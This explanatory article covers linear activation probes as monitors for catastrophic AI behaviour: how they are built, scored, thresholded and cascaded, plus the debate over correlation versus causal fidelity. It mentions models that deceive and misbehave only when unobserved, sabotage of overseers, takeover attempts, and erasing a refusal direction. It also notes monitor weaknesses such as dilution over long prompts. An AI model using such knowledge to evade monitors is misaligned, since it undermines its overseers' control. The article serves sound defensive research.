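# Linear probes as monitors for catastrophic AI behaviour: correlation, causation and generalisation

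## What is a linear probe, and how is it used as a monitor?

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is the internal activity of a neural network. A language model computes thousands of numbers for every word it processes. The probe multiplies each of those numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and returns one score. Researchers first used probes to study what information a network holds at which depth. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes how researchers have since begun using them as monitors.

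A monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed model, scores each conversation and raises an alarm when the score is high. It might be built to detect a user's request for help with a weapon, or a lie in the model's reply. AI safety researchers worry most about the model itself attempting something catastrophic, such as planting a backdoor in its developer's code.

To work as a monitor, a probe only needs to produce a score that rises when the behaviour is present. It can do this even if the direction it uses plays no part in how the model produces the behaviour. Whether developers should be concerned about this is disputed, and much depends on how far the data in deployment differ from the data used to fit the probe.

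### Activations and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using what the model has already computed for that token and the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation, written $h$. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations holds 8,192 numbers. Because the layers use information from earlier tokens, the activation for a sentence's last token can carry information about the whole sentence.

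A linear probe consists of a direction $w$, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a constant $b$. Its score is

$$w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b.$$

For example, if $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1, 0, 2)$ and $b = -1$, the score is $2 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 2$. If the developer has set the threshold at 1.5, this activation triggers an alarm. Geometrically, $w$ is an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, and the score measures how far along the arrow an activation lies. Moving the activation at right angles to the arrow doesn't change the score.

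Many probes then pass the score through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 so that it looks like a probability. This keeps the scores in the same order, so every threshold on one scale has an equivalent on the other.

### Building the monitor

Building a probe starts with a set of texts that contain the behaviour (positive examples) and a set that do not (negative examples). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to flag conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, and they had GPT-4o write both sets. Its first attempts relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so a probe could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. To reduce this risk, they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for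 each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded ambiguous texts, and texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial".

Next the developer runs every text through the model and saves the activations at one layer. Choosing the layer is mostly trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the training data, testing it on the rest, and rotating the parts. On Llama-3.3-70B the accuracy rose until layer 30 and then slowly declined. (They used layer 31, on the strength of an earlier run.)

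Developers usually find the probe's direction by fitting a logistic regression to the labelled activations. This searches for the $w$ and $b$ that bring $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones. Each positive example adds $-\log \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ to a penalty, and each negative example adds $-\log(1 - \sigma(w \cdot h + b))$, so a confident mistake adds far more than an uncertain one. The computer adjusts $w$ and $b$ in small steps until the total stops falling. Most developers also penalise large weights, which is called regularisation, to discourage the probe from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. A probe produced by this kind of fitting is called a trained probe.

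The mean-difference probe involves no search. The developer averages the activations of the positive examples to get $\mu_+$, averages those of the negative examples to get $\mu_-$, and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

The arrow runs from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives this formula and a variant, the covariance-adjusted probe, which multiplies the difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$. This is the inverse of a matrix that records how activations vary and which of their numbers vary together. Statisticians call the variant the Fisher or linear discriminant, and it is optimal for data of a certain shape.

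A probe scores one token at a time, and a conversation may have thousands of tokens, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the scores. Three rules are common:

| Rule | Score for the whole text | What the rule responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all token scores | content spread through the text |
| Maximum | highest token score | a single strong passage or word |
| Last token | score at the final token | whatever the model has carried forward to the end |

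The rule for combining token scores affects what a probe detects. If ten tokens in a text of a thousand score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, saw the mean dilute high scores in this way when they worked on requests for biological weapons. They replaced it with the highest value reached by a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), whose findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* informed Google's deployment of probes in its Gemini models, found that a linear probe using the mean missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts. With the running average it missed under 2%, but the share of harmless long prompts that set off an alarm rose from 0.5% to about 14%. On the shorter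 conversations that McKenzie and colleagues used, the mean did well and the last token's score did consistently badly.

The last step is to set the threshold, which a developer can do with harmless data alone. The developer scores a large set of harmless texts, decides what share of them may trigger an alarm, and picks the score that only this share exceeds. In a 2023 experiment on detecting advice about theft, Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used 805 harmless texts and set the threshold so that eight of them, or 1%, would trigger the monitor. A threshold for one false alarm in ten thousand would require a much larger set, since 805 texts are too few to measure such a rare event reliably. The chosen false-alarm rate also holds only as long as the harmless traffic in deployment resembles the harmless texts in the set.

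When labelled attacks are available, a developer can choose the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are such a small part of the traffic.

### Measuring a monitor

The most common measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means every positive scores above every negative, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples overall, so it does not depend on any threshold.

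A monitor in use has a threshold, and two rates describe its performance at that threshold. The hit rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so any monitor can catch more harmful cases by flagging more cases overall. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) therefore compares monitors at the same false-alarm rate.

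A small example shows how much AUROC and the hit rate at a given false-alarm rate can differ. Five harmful texts score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Of ten harmless texts, one scores 0.90 and the other nine score below 0.40. There are 50 ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one. The top harmful text scores higher than all ten harmless texts, and each of the other four scores higher than nine. The harmful text therefore scores higher in 46 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold at 0.45, the monitor catches all five harmful texts and raises one false alarm, a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the developer can tolerate no false alarms on these texts, the one high-scoring harmless text forces the threshold above 0.90, and the hit rate drops to 20%. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on how the texts are ranked.

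Real probes, too, can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still miss most of the cases they are meant to catch when the false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use software tools, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets. The best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a classifier. Some developers therefore use a different measure. Cunningham and colleagues compute the area under the ROC curve with false-alarm rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

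### Terms for data and for causes

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the probe's training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam in emails from the company Enron. They then tested the probes in-distribution on other Enron emails and out-of-distribution on a set of spam text messages.

A separate distinction is who wrote the text. An on-policy example is text that the monitored model produced itself, and an off-policy example is text from another source that a researcher fed to the model. The spam emails were off-policy. For an on-policy task, Tyagi and Heimersheim used MASK, an honesty benchmark that first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to answer otherwise. They trained probes on activations from the false answers the model gave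 under pressure. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because they often coincide in practice. For example, a developer who trains a probe on off-policy examples and applies it to the model's own output has moved it out of distribution. But a probe that is trained on human-written emails and classifies other human-written emails is both off-policy and in-distribution.

To find out whether a direction plays a part in a behaviour, researchers intervene on the activations. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model is running, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ for some strength $\alpha$, and the researcher watches whether the output changes. Erasure takes the direction out, replacing $h$ with

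$$h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which every activation has the same score along $w$, namely zero before the constant. The researcher then looks for what the model can no longer do. Mishra and colleagues cite a well-known case, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions, erased it, and found that the model stopped refusing.

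A probe's causal fidelity is the degree to which the model uses the probe's direction to produce the behaviour. For monitors, correlation means how well the probe's score predicts the label, for whatever reason. A probe may correlate strongly with the label even if the model makes little use of its direction. It may also predict well only because the words of the text reveal the label. To check for this, researchers fit a text baseline, a classifier that sees the text of the same examples but not the activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the activations added nothing on that test.

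### Why catastrophic behaviour is a special target

A developer who wants to detect an AI system's first attempt to sabotage its overseers has no examples to work from, unlike a developer building a spam filter, who has millions. Tyagi and Heimersheim give two reasons why examples may stay scarce in future systems. Training may have succeeded in making the behaviour rare, or the model may be deceptive and misbehave only when it expects to escape detection. They want monitors to be ready for the second case, because developers can't tell the two apart from the lack of examples.

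Even an apparent example of deception may be hard to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack cases they can confidently call strategic deception, because the label depends on claims about what the model believes and wants. A model that states a falsehood may be deceiving someone, playing a role that the prompt suggested, or reacting to a cue more or less by reflex. Uncertain labels are a problem for testing as well as training, since a probe's hit rate means little if the test examples labelled deceptive may not be deceptive.

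Developers therefore train on substitutes. Checkervarty describes the training data for such probes as "almost always synthetic" and usually written by a language model. Redwood Research proposed training what it called coup probes on human-written examples of attempted takeovers, and accepted that the monitored model would have been very unlikely to produce those texts itself. Harmless examples are plentiful, and using more of them can help when positive examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 emails in the spam task) gave an average AUROC about 0.05 higher on both their tasks than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The advantage had nearly disappeared by 50 positives.

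Missed detections and false alarms also have unequal consequences. A single missed catastrophe may be irreversible, which is a reason to set a low threshold for raising an alarm. But the behaviour is so rare that almost every alarm is false, and someone has to review each one. Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones. If each review takes five minutes, that is over 800 hours of work a day. A rate of 0.1% reduces this to about 80 hours, but the monitor may then miss many of the dangerous conversations. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, which is why performance at low false-alarm rates gets so much attention.

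### The cascade

The standard response is a cascade, in which the probe scores every conversation and those above a threshold go to a slower, more accurate reviewer, which may be a large language model or a person. A false alarm then leads to an extra review, not a wrongful refusal, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Redwood Research thought probes most useful where reviewing an action is easy but expensive and where the danger lies in a few actions, each serious by itself. A cascade would work less well against harm that builds up from thousands of slightly bad actions.

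Cascades differ in which conversations they pass on. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system treats conversations scoring below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and consults a language model only about those in between. McKenzie and colleagues pass on the conversations whose scores are nearest the median and average the two verdicts. For rare catastrophes, the simple version, which sends the highest scores to review, seems the natural fit, because a conversation with a median score in ordinary traffic is almost certainly harmless.

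Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of the simple version as

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of stage 1} + f \times \text{cost of stage 2},$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless conversations that reach the second stage. They put a probe at an illustrative 0.1% of the cost of running the monitored model. If the second stage costs as much as the monitored model itself and sees 5% of the traffic, the total is 5.1%, against 100% for reviewing everything. In their tests the best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The developer Anthropic has since put such a system into production, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the extra computation as roughly 1%, where its earlier safeguard without probes had needed 23.7%.

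In the simple version, a harmful conversation that the probe scores too low never reaches the reviewer, so the whole system can't catch more harmful conversations than the probe flags. If the probe flags 80% of them, even a perfect reviewer catches only 80%.

A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model must compute anyway to answer, and normally discards afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token to read a conversation, while a mean-rule probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000. The saving depends on having access to the monitored model's activations. In *AgentDecept*, the agents were Gemini models but the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, so the researchers first had to replay every run through GLM-4.7-Flash, which takes as much computation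 as any other reading by a model of that size.

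## Why does correlation decide how good a monitor is on familiar data?

The claim that a monitor needs correlation, but mostly doesn't need causal fidelity, comes from an online exchange in 2023. After Redwood Research published its proposal for coup probes, readers asked how these differed from the methods for reading and changing a model's activations in *Representation Engineering* (2023) by Zou, Phan and colleagues.

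The usual method there for finding a direction is linear artificial tomography, or LAT. The researcher puts each text into a template, such as a request to state how much of some concept the text contains, and records the activation at the last token. The researcher then pairs the activations, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This direction works as a linear probe.

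Andy Zou, who led that work, objected to treating LAT as ordinary probing, though he accepted that probes belong to the same family of reading methods. He said that LAT often uses no labels, and that his group had found that ordinary linear probing often generalises badly and is ineffective for controlling a model. He attributed LAT's success to careful choice of the prompt's task and of where to read the activations.

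Fabien Roger replied that doing without labels helps mainly when a concept is hard to label and comes in clean pairs of examples, and he didn't expect this to be true of takeover attempts. He also wrote that "for monitoring, we mostly care about correlation". By that standard, LAT was worse than an ordinary probe on data like the training data, and it was unclear whether it was better on other data. He added that if causal fidelity does help a probe generalise, LAT loses to the mean-difference probe, which he noted is just an ordinary probe with strong enough regularisation.

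Roger was relying on a comparison in Zou's own paper. Zou and colleagues took pairs of scenarios from an ethics dataset, one with a more desirable outcome than the other, and looked for a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B that tracked how desirable a scenario was. They found directions in several ways and gave each one three tests:

- For correlation, they measured how accurately the direction sorted held-out scenarios.
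- For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, steering it along the direction and then the opposite way. A sentiment classifier judged whether the first continuation was more positive.
- For termination, they erased the direction and measured how far accuracy fell.

Logistic regression found the most accurate direction, but steering along it had little or no effect on the model's output. The principal-component method had a clear effect in all three tests, and the mean difference did best overall.

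Zou and Roger could both cite this result. To Zou, it showed that an accurate probe may have found only a by-product of what the model is doing. Roger did not consider that a defect in a monitor, because a monitor never steers anything. *Representation Engineering* argues that causal tests matter because a reading method that also gives control deserves more trust, and a finding that passes several kinds of test is more likely to hold outside the original experiment. This comparison could not check that prediction about unfamiliar data, because the held-out scenarios came from the same dataset as the scenarios used to find the directions.

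### A monitor reads and does not intervene

The argument for Roger's position starts from the fact that the probe changes nothing in the model before an alarm goes off. Only each text's score and true label therefore matter, and the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC all follow from these.

The joint distribution of scores and labels describes how often each score occurs with each label. If two probes have the same joint distribution on some source of data, they have the same error rates at every threshold, even if erasing one probe's direction would stop the behaviour and erasing the other's would do nothing. Causes can affect the error rates on this data only through the joint distribution, which a developer with enough labelled examples can measure directly.

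Doctors evaluate blood tests in the same way. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, discusses two substances in the blood that help to detect pancreatic cancer. One alone gives an AUROC of 0.87 and the other 0.68, and a logistic regression on both gives 0.91. These scores don't depend on whether either substance helps to cause the cancer. Causation would matter a great deal to someone designing a drug, just as it does to a researcher trying to steer a model.

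### The best score a monitor can have

If only the joint distribution counts, there is a definite answer to which score is best. It is the likelihood ratio,

$$L(h) = \frac{p(h \mid \text{harmful})}{p(h \mid \text{harmless})},$$

which compares how common an activation is among harmful texts with how common it is among harmless ones. A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose activations fall into four regions:

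| Region | Share of harmful texts | Share of harmless texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |
| B | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| C | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| D | 20% | 90% | 0.2 |

A developer who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1% should flag A and B, which catches half of the harmful texts. Replacing B with a part of C that adds the same 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate would catch fewer, because that part contains only 1.7% of the harmful texts, while B contains 20%.

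The general proof uses the same kind of swap. Suppose a rule flags some activations with a low likelihood ratio and lets through others with a higher one. Swapping the two in amounts that contain equal shares of the harmless texts raises the hit rate and keeps the false-alarm rate the same. A rule that flags everything above some value of the likelihood ratio leaves no such swap to make. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933.

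Broemeling lists the consequences. The likelihood ratio gives the highest hit rate at every false-alarm rate, and the lowest false-alarm rate at every hit rate. With a suitable threshold it also gives the fewest errors overall and the lowest expected cost, whatever the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm. Any score that puts texts in the same order does equally well. One such score is the probability that a text is harmful given its activation, because by Bayes' theorem

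$$\log \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid h)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid h)} = \log \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \log L(h),$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every text. So the ideal monitor on familiar data reports how probable harm is, given the activation. Knowing which directions the model uses would help only by improving the estimate of that probability.

Estimating $L(h)$ for activations with thousands of numbers is usually very hard. It becomes easy if each class of activations has a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and the two classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus $\frac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Subtracting the harmless version from the harmful one cancels the terms that are quadratic in $h$, since $\Sigma$ is the same in both, and leaves

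$$\log L(h) = (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(h - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}\right).$$

This is a linear probe with direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, the covariance-adjusted probe. Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026) derive this result for medical tests in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply it to language models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, stating that with such classes no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

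For Gaussian classes like these, a single number describes how well a linear probe performs. Its separation is the gap between the two classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The AUROC follows from it:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUROC compares two randomly chosen scores, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one. The hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% is $\Phi(\text{separation} - 2.33)$, because 1% of harmless scores lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean.

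### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Harmless texts average $(0, 0)$ and harmful texts average $(1, 0)$, so the class means differ only in $h_1$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A monitor that reads only $h_2$ has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that the model produces the harmful behaviour from $h_1$ alone, so steering along $h_2$ does not affect it.

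The mean-difference probe has direction $(1, 0)$. It ignores $h_2$ and points exactly along the coordinate the model uses. The gap between mean scores is 1 and so is the standard deviation, which gives a separation of 1.00. The covariance-adjusted probe has weights proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The gap is still 1, because the average of $h_2$ is the same in both classes, but the variance of the score falls to

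$$1 + 0.8^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36.$$

The standard deviation is then 0.6, and the separation is $1/0.6 = 1.67$.

| | Mean-difference probe | Covariance-adjusted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| Separation | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hit rate at 10% false alarms | 39% | 65% |
| Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 9% | 25% |
| Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms | 2% | 8% |

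The improvement comes from noise that the two coordinates share. Perhaps both rise when a text is formal, whether or not it is harmful. A high $h_2$ then indicates that formality has raised $h_1$ too, and the weight of −0.8 subtracts that increase. The mean-difference probe gives a text with activation $(1.2, 1.5)$ a score of 1.2, which is more typical of harmful texts than harmless ones. But harmless texts with $h_2 = 1.5$ have $h_1 = 1.2$ on average, so the adjusted score is 0. This activation is four times as common among harmless texts as among harmful ones. A text at $(0.6, -0.5)$ has a mean-difference score of 0.6 but an adjusted score of 1.0. Its activation is four times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones, so the mean-difference probe ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

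So a probe that partly relies on a coordinate with no role in the behaviour beats a probe with perfect causal fidelity, as long as the correlation between the coordinates stays the same as in training.

Judging coordinates one at a time is also risky, because a coordinate that predicts nothing alone can improve a probe far more than one that predicts well alone. Suppose $h_2$ differed between the classes by 1, as $h_1$ does, with the correlation still 0.8. Its AUROC alone would be 0.76, but adding it to $h_1$ would raise the separation only from 1.00 to 1.05, because the two coordinates would carry mostly the same information. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* found similar redundancy in a simulation of medical measurements, where combining them added less the more strongly they correlated.

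### Do real activations behave this way?

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive and negative reviews of restaurants and shops. For each model and concept, they built a series of directions ranging from a strongly covariance-adjusted one to the mean difference. They measured how well each direction worked as a probe on held-out texts, and how far steering along it moved the model when its side effect on unrelated text was held fixed.

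In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes were well towards the covariance-adjusted end. They reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at or near the probing optimum shifted the model's preference for the true answer 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, although directions in between steered better than either. The held-out texts came from the same datasets as the texts used to compute the directions, so these results are evidence about familiar data only.

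However, a more causally faithful probe need not be less accurate. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to true and false statements. Probes based on the mean difference were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on the model's outputs. Marks and Tegmark applied a covariance adjustment when they knew the covariance of the data to be classified, as they would if those data came from the same source as the training set. The likelihood-ratio argument supports the adjustment in this case.

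### What a higher hit rate buys

Suppose again that a developer monitors a million outputs, ten of them harmful, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Any probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms at that rate. Of the two probes in the example, the mean-difference probe would also flag an average of 0.9 of the ten harmful outputs and the covariance-adjusted probe 2.5, so using the better probe would add fewer than two outputs to review.

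Lowering the threshold to get the same improvement takes far more review time. For the mean-difference probe to catch 2.5 of the ten, its false-alarm rate would have to rise to 4.9%, or about 48,500 false alarms. At five minutes each, the additional reviews would take about 3,200 hours.

Catching one harmful output may be enough to alert the developer to the rest. If the ten harmful outputs were independent, the chance of catching at least one would be 62% with the mean-difference probe and 95% with the adjusted probe. Both figures are probably too high, because ten attempts by the same model are likely to look alike, and a probe that misses one will tend to miss the others.

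The AUROC can hide differences of this size. Suppose the scores of harmless outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and three monitors differ in how widely the scores of harmful outputs spread. If both groups are Gaussian and the harmful scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the AUROC is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+s^2})$. Choosing $m$ to keep the AUROC at 0.88 gives:

| Spread of harmful scores ($s$) | AUROC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
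|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 53% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 65% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 75% | 56% |

Two monitors with the same AUROC, each with 10,000 false alarms, catch on average 0.2 and 5.6 of the ten harmful outputs. They can differ this much because the AUROC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A monitor that caught nothing at false-alarm rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99 but be useless to this developer.

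The likelihood ratio gives the highest hit rate at every false-alarm rate, so a developer who had it would not need to choose which rates to favour. Real probes only approximate it, and one probe may do better at a 10% false-alarm rate while another does better at 1%. The relevant measure of correlation is therefore the probe's hit rate at the false-alarm rate the developer can tolerate.

### When the argument holds

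The likelihood ratio is the best score for any two distributions, but a linear probe attains it only in special cases, such as Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Sewak and colleagues show that if the covariances differ, the log of the likelihood ratio gains a quadratic term that no linear score can reproduce. In an extreme case, where both classes are Gaussian and harmful activations have the same mean as harmless ones but a wider spread, every linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though activations far from the centre would be strong evidence of harm. When both the means and the covariances differ, the linear score with the highest AUROC uses the sum of the two covariance matrices in place of $\Sigma$, a result of Su and Liu given in *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data*. That score is not necessarily the best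 linear one at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The labels must also be right, or at least wrong in a harmless way. Suppose labellers flip each label at random with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the text. The probability that a text carries the label "harmful" is then

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid h),$$

which still rises with the true probability if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The best ranking stays the same, though learning it takes more data. Systematic mistakes are worse. If labellers mark every rude text as harmful, the best score for predicting their labels is partly a detector of rudeness, and a test set with the same labels will not reveal the problem.

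Even rare random labelling mistakes can ruin the measurement of a hit rate. If labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of the million outputs as harmful, the outputs labelled harmful will include about 1,000 mistakes and only ten real cases. The measured hit rate will then depend almost entirely on how often the monitor flags the mislabelled outputs.

Estimating the best score takes a lot of data. For Llama-3.3-70B, a mean has 8,192 entries, but a covariance matrix has more than 33 million distinct ones. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix lacks the inverse needed to compute the fully adjusted probe. To get around this, Sadeghi and Becker blended their estimate with a simpler matrix that treats all directions alike. Probing worked best when they mixed the two in equal or nearly equal parts. The gastric emptying study also found that small samples make the estimated weights vary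 widely, especially with the covariance-adjusted method. A mean-difference probe may therefore win on familiar data when examples are few because it has less to estimate, which would not be evidence that causal fidelity is valuable.

Finally, harmful texts must keep producing the same distribution of activations, and so must harmless texts. The proportion of harmful texts can change, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate are each computed within one class. For catastrophic behaviour, the condition is easiest to meet for harmless texts, which a developer can draw from the traffic the monitor will face. But a hit rate measured on substitutes for harmful texts applies to real attempts only if the substitutes and the real attempts produce similar activations.

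## How does a mean-difference probe differ from a trained one?

Roger called the mean-difference probe an ordinary probe with strong enough regularisation. If he is right, a developer can move smoothly from a trained probe to a mean-difference one by increasing the regularisation, and every setting in between also gives a probe. As regularisation increases, the probe takes less account of the variation within each class.

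### One family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker write the whole range as

$$w(\lambda) \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within a class (averaged over the two classes), $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the setting. The sign $\propto$ means "points the same way as", which is enough because the length of $w$ doesn't affect how a probe ranks texts.

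The covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let $e_k$ be the variance along the $k$-th direction. The formula splits $\Delta\mu$ into its parts along these directions and divides each part by $e_k + \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is far larger than every variance, the divisors are nearly equal, so $w$ points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the divisors approach the variances and $w$ becomes the covariance-adjusted probe, which gives less weight to the parts of $\Delta\mu$ along high-variance directions.

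In the earlier example with two coordinates, both variances were 1, the correlation was 0.8 and the mean difference was $(1, 0)$. The formula gives weights proportional to $(1, -0.8/(1+\lambda))$:

| $\lambda$ | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (covariance-adjusted) | (1, −0.80) | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 |
| very large (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

Whether $\lambda$ is large or small depends on the variances, so Sadeghi and Becker measure it in units of $\tau$, the within-class variance averaged over the activation's dimensions. At $\lambda = \tau$, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a matrix that treats all directions alike. They found that $\tau$ was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore gives about $100\tau$ in the Llama model, which is close to the mean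 difference, and less than $0.0003\tau$ in the Gemma model, which is close to using the estimated covariance alone. Reusing the same $\lambda$ on another model without rescaling the activations may produce quite a different kind of probe.

The lower limit changes when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is the usual situation. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the covariance for truthfulness from 2,944 answers, while activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. Once the two class means are subtracted, 2,944 examples can vary along at most 2,942 directions, so the estimated variance is zero along at least 1,154 others. Activations surely vary along those directions too, but the sample is too small to show it. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula divides the parts of $\Delta\mu$ along those directions by a number close to zero, which makes them far larger than the rest.

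In the limit, only the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies outside all the within-class variation in the sample remains. Along that direction, all positive training examples share one score and all negative ones share another. The separation on the training data is therefore infinite, but this is partly an accident of the sample, and new texts will not separate as cleanly. This limit is not the Fisher discriminant, and a developer with few examples has good reason to stop well short of it.

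A probe trained by logistic regression finds the covariance-adjusted direction when data are plentiful and the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some hyperplane usually separates the training classes perfectly. In that case, as the regularisation penalty shrinks to zero, logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes. This is why Sadeghi and Becker limit their results to the family given by the formula.

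### Why a strong penalty gives the mean difference

Roger's claim is about logistic regression, and his derivation is short. Take equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and add the average penalty on the positives to the average penalty on the negatives:

$$L = \operatorname*{avg}_{+}\,\log\left(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}\right) + \operatorname*{avg}_{-}\,\log\left(1+e^{\,w\cdot h+b}\right).$$

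This is the usual logistic penalty with the sigmoid written out. Regularisation with an L2 penalty adds $\frac{c}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where a larger $c$ makes large weights more expensive. If $c$ is very large, the best $w$ is tiny, and $w \cdot h$ is close to zero for every example. Over so short a range each curve is almost a straight line, so Roger replaces it with its tangent:

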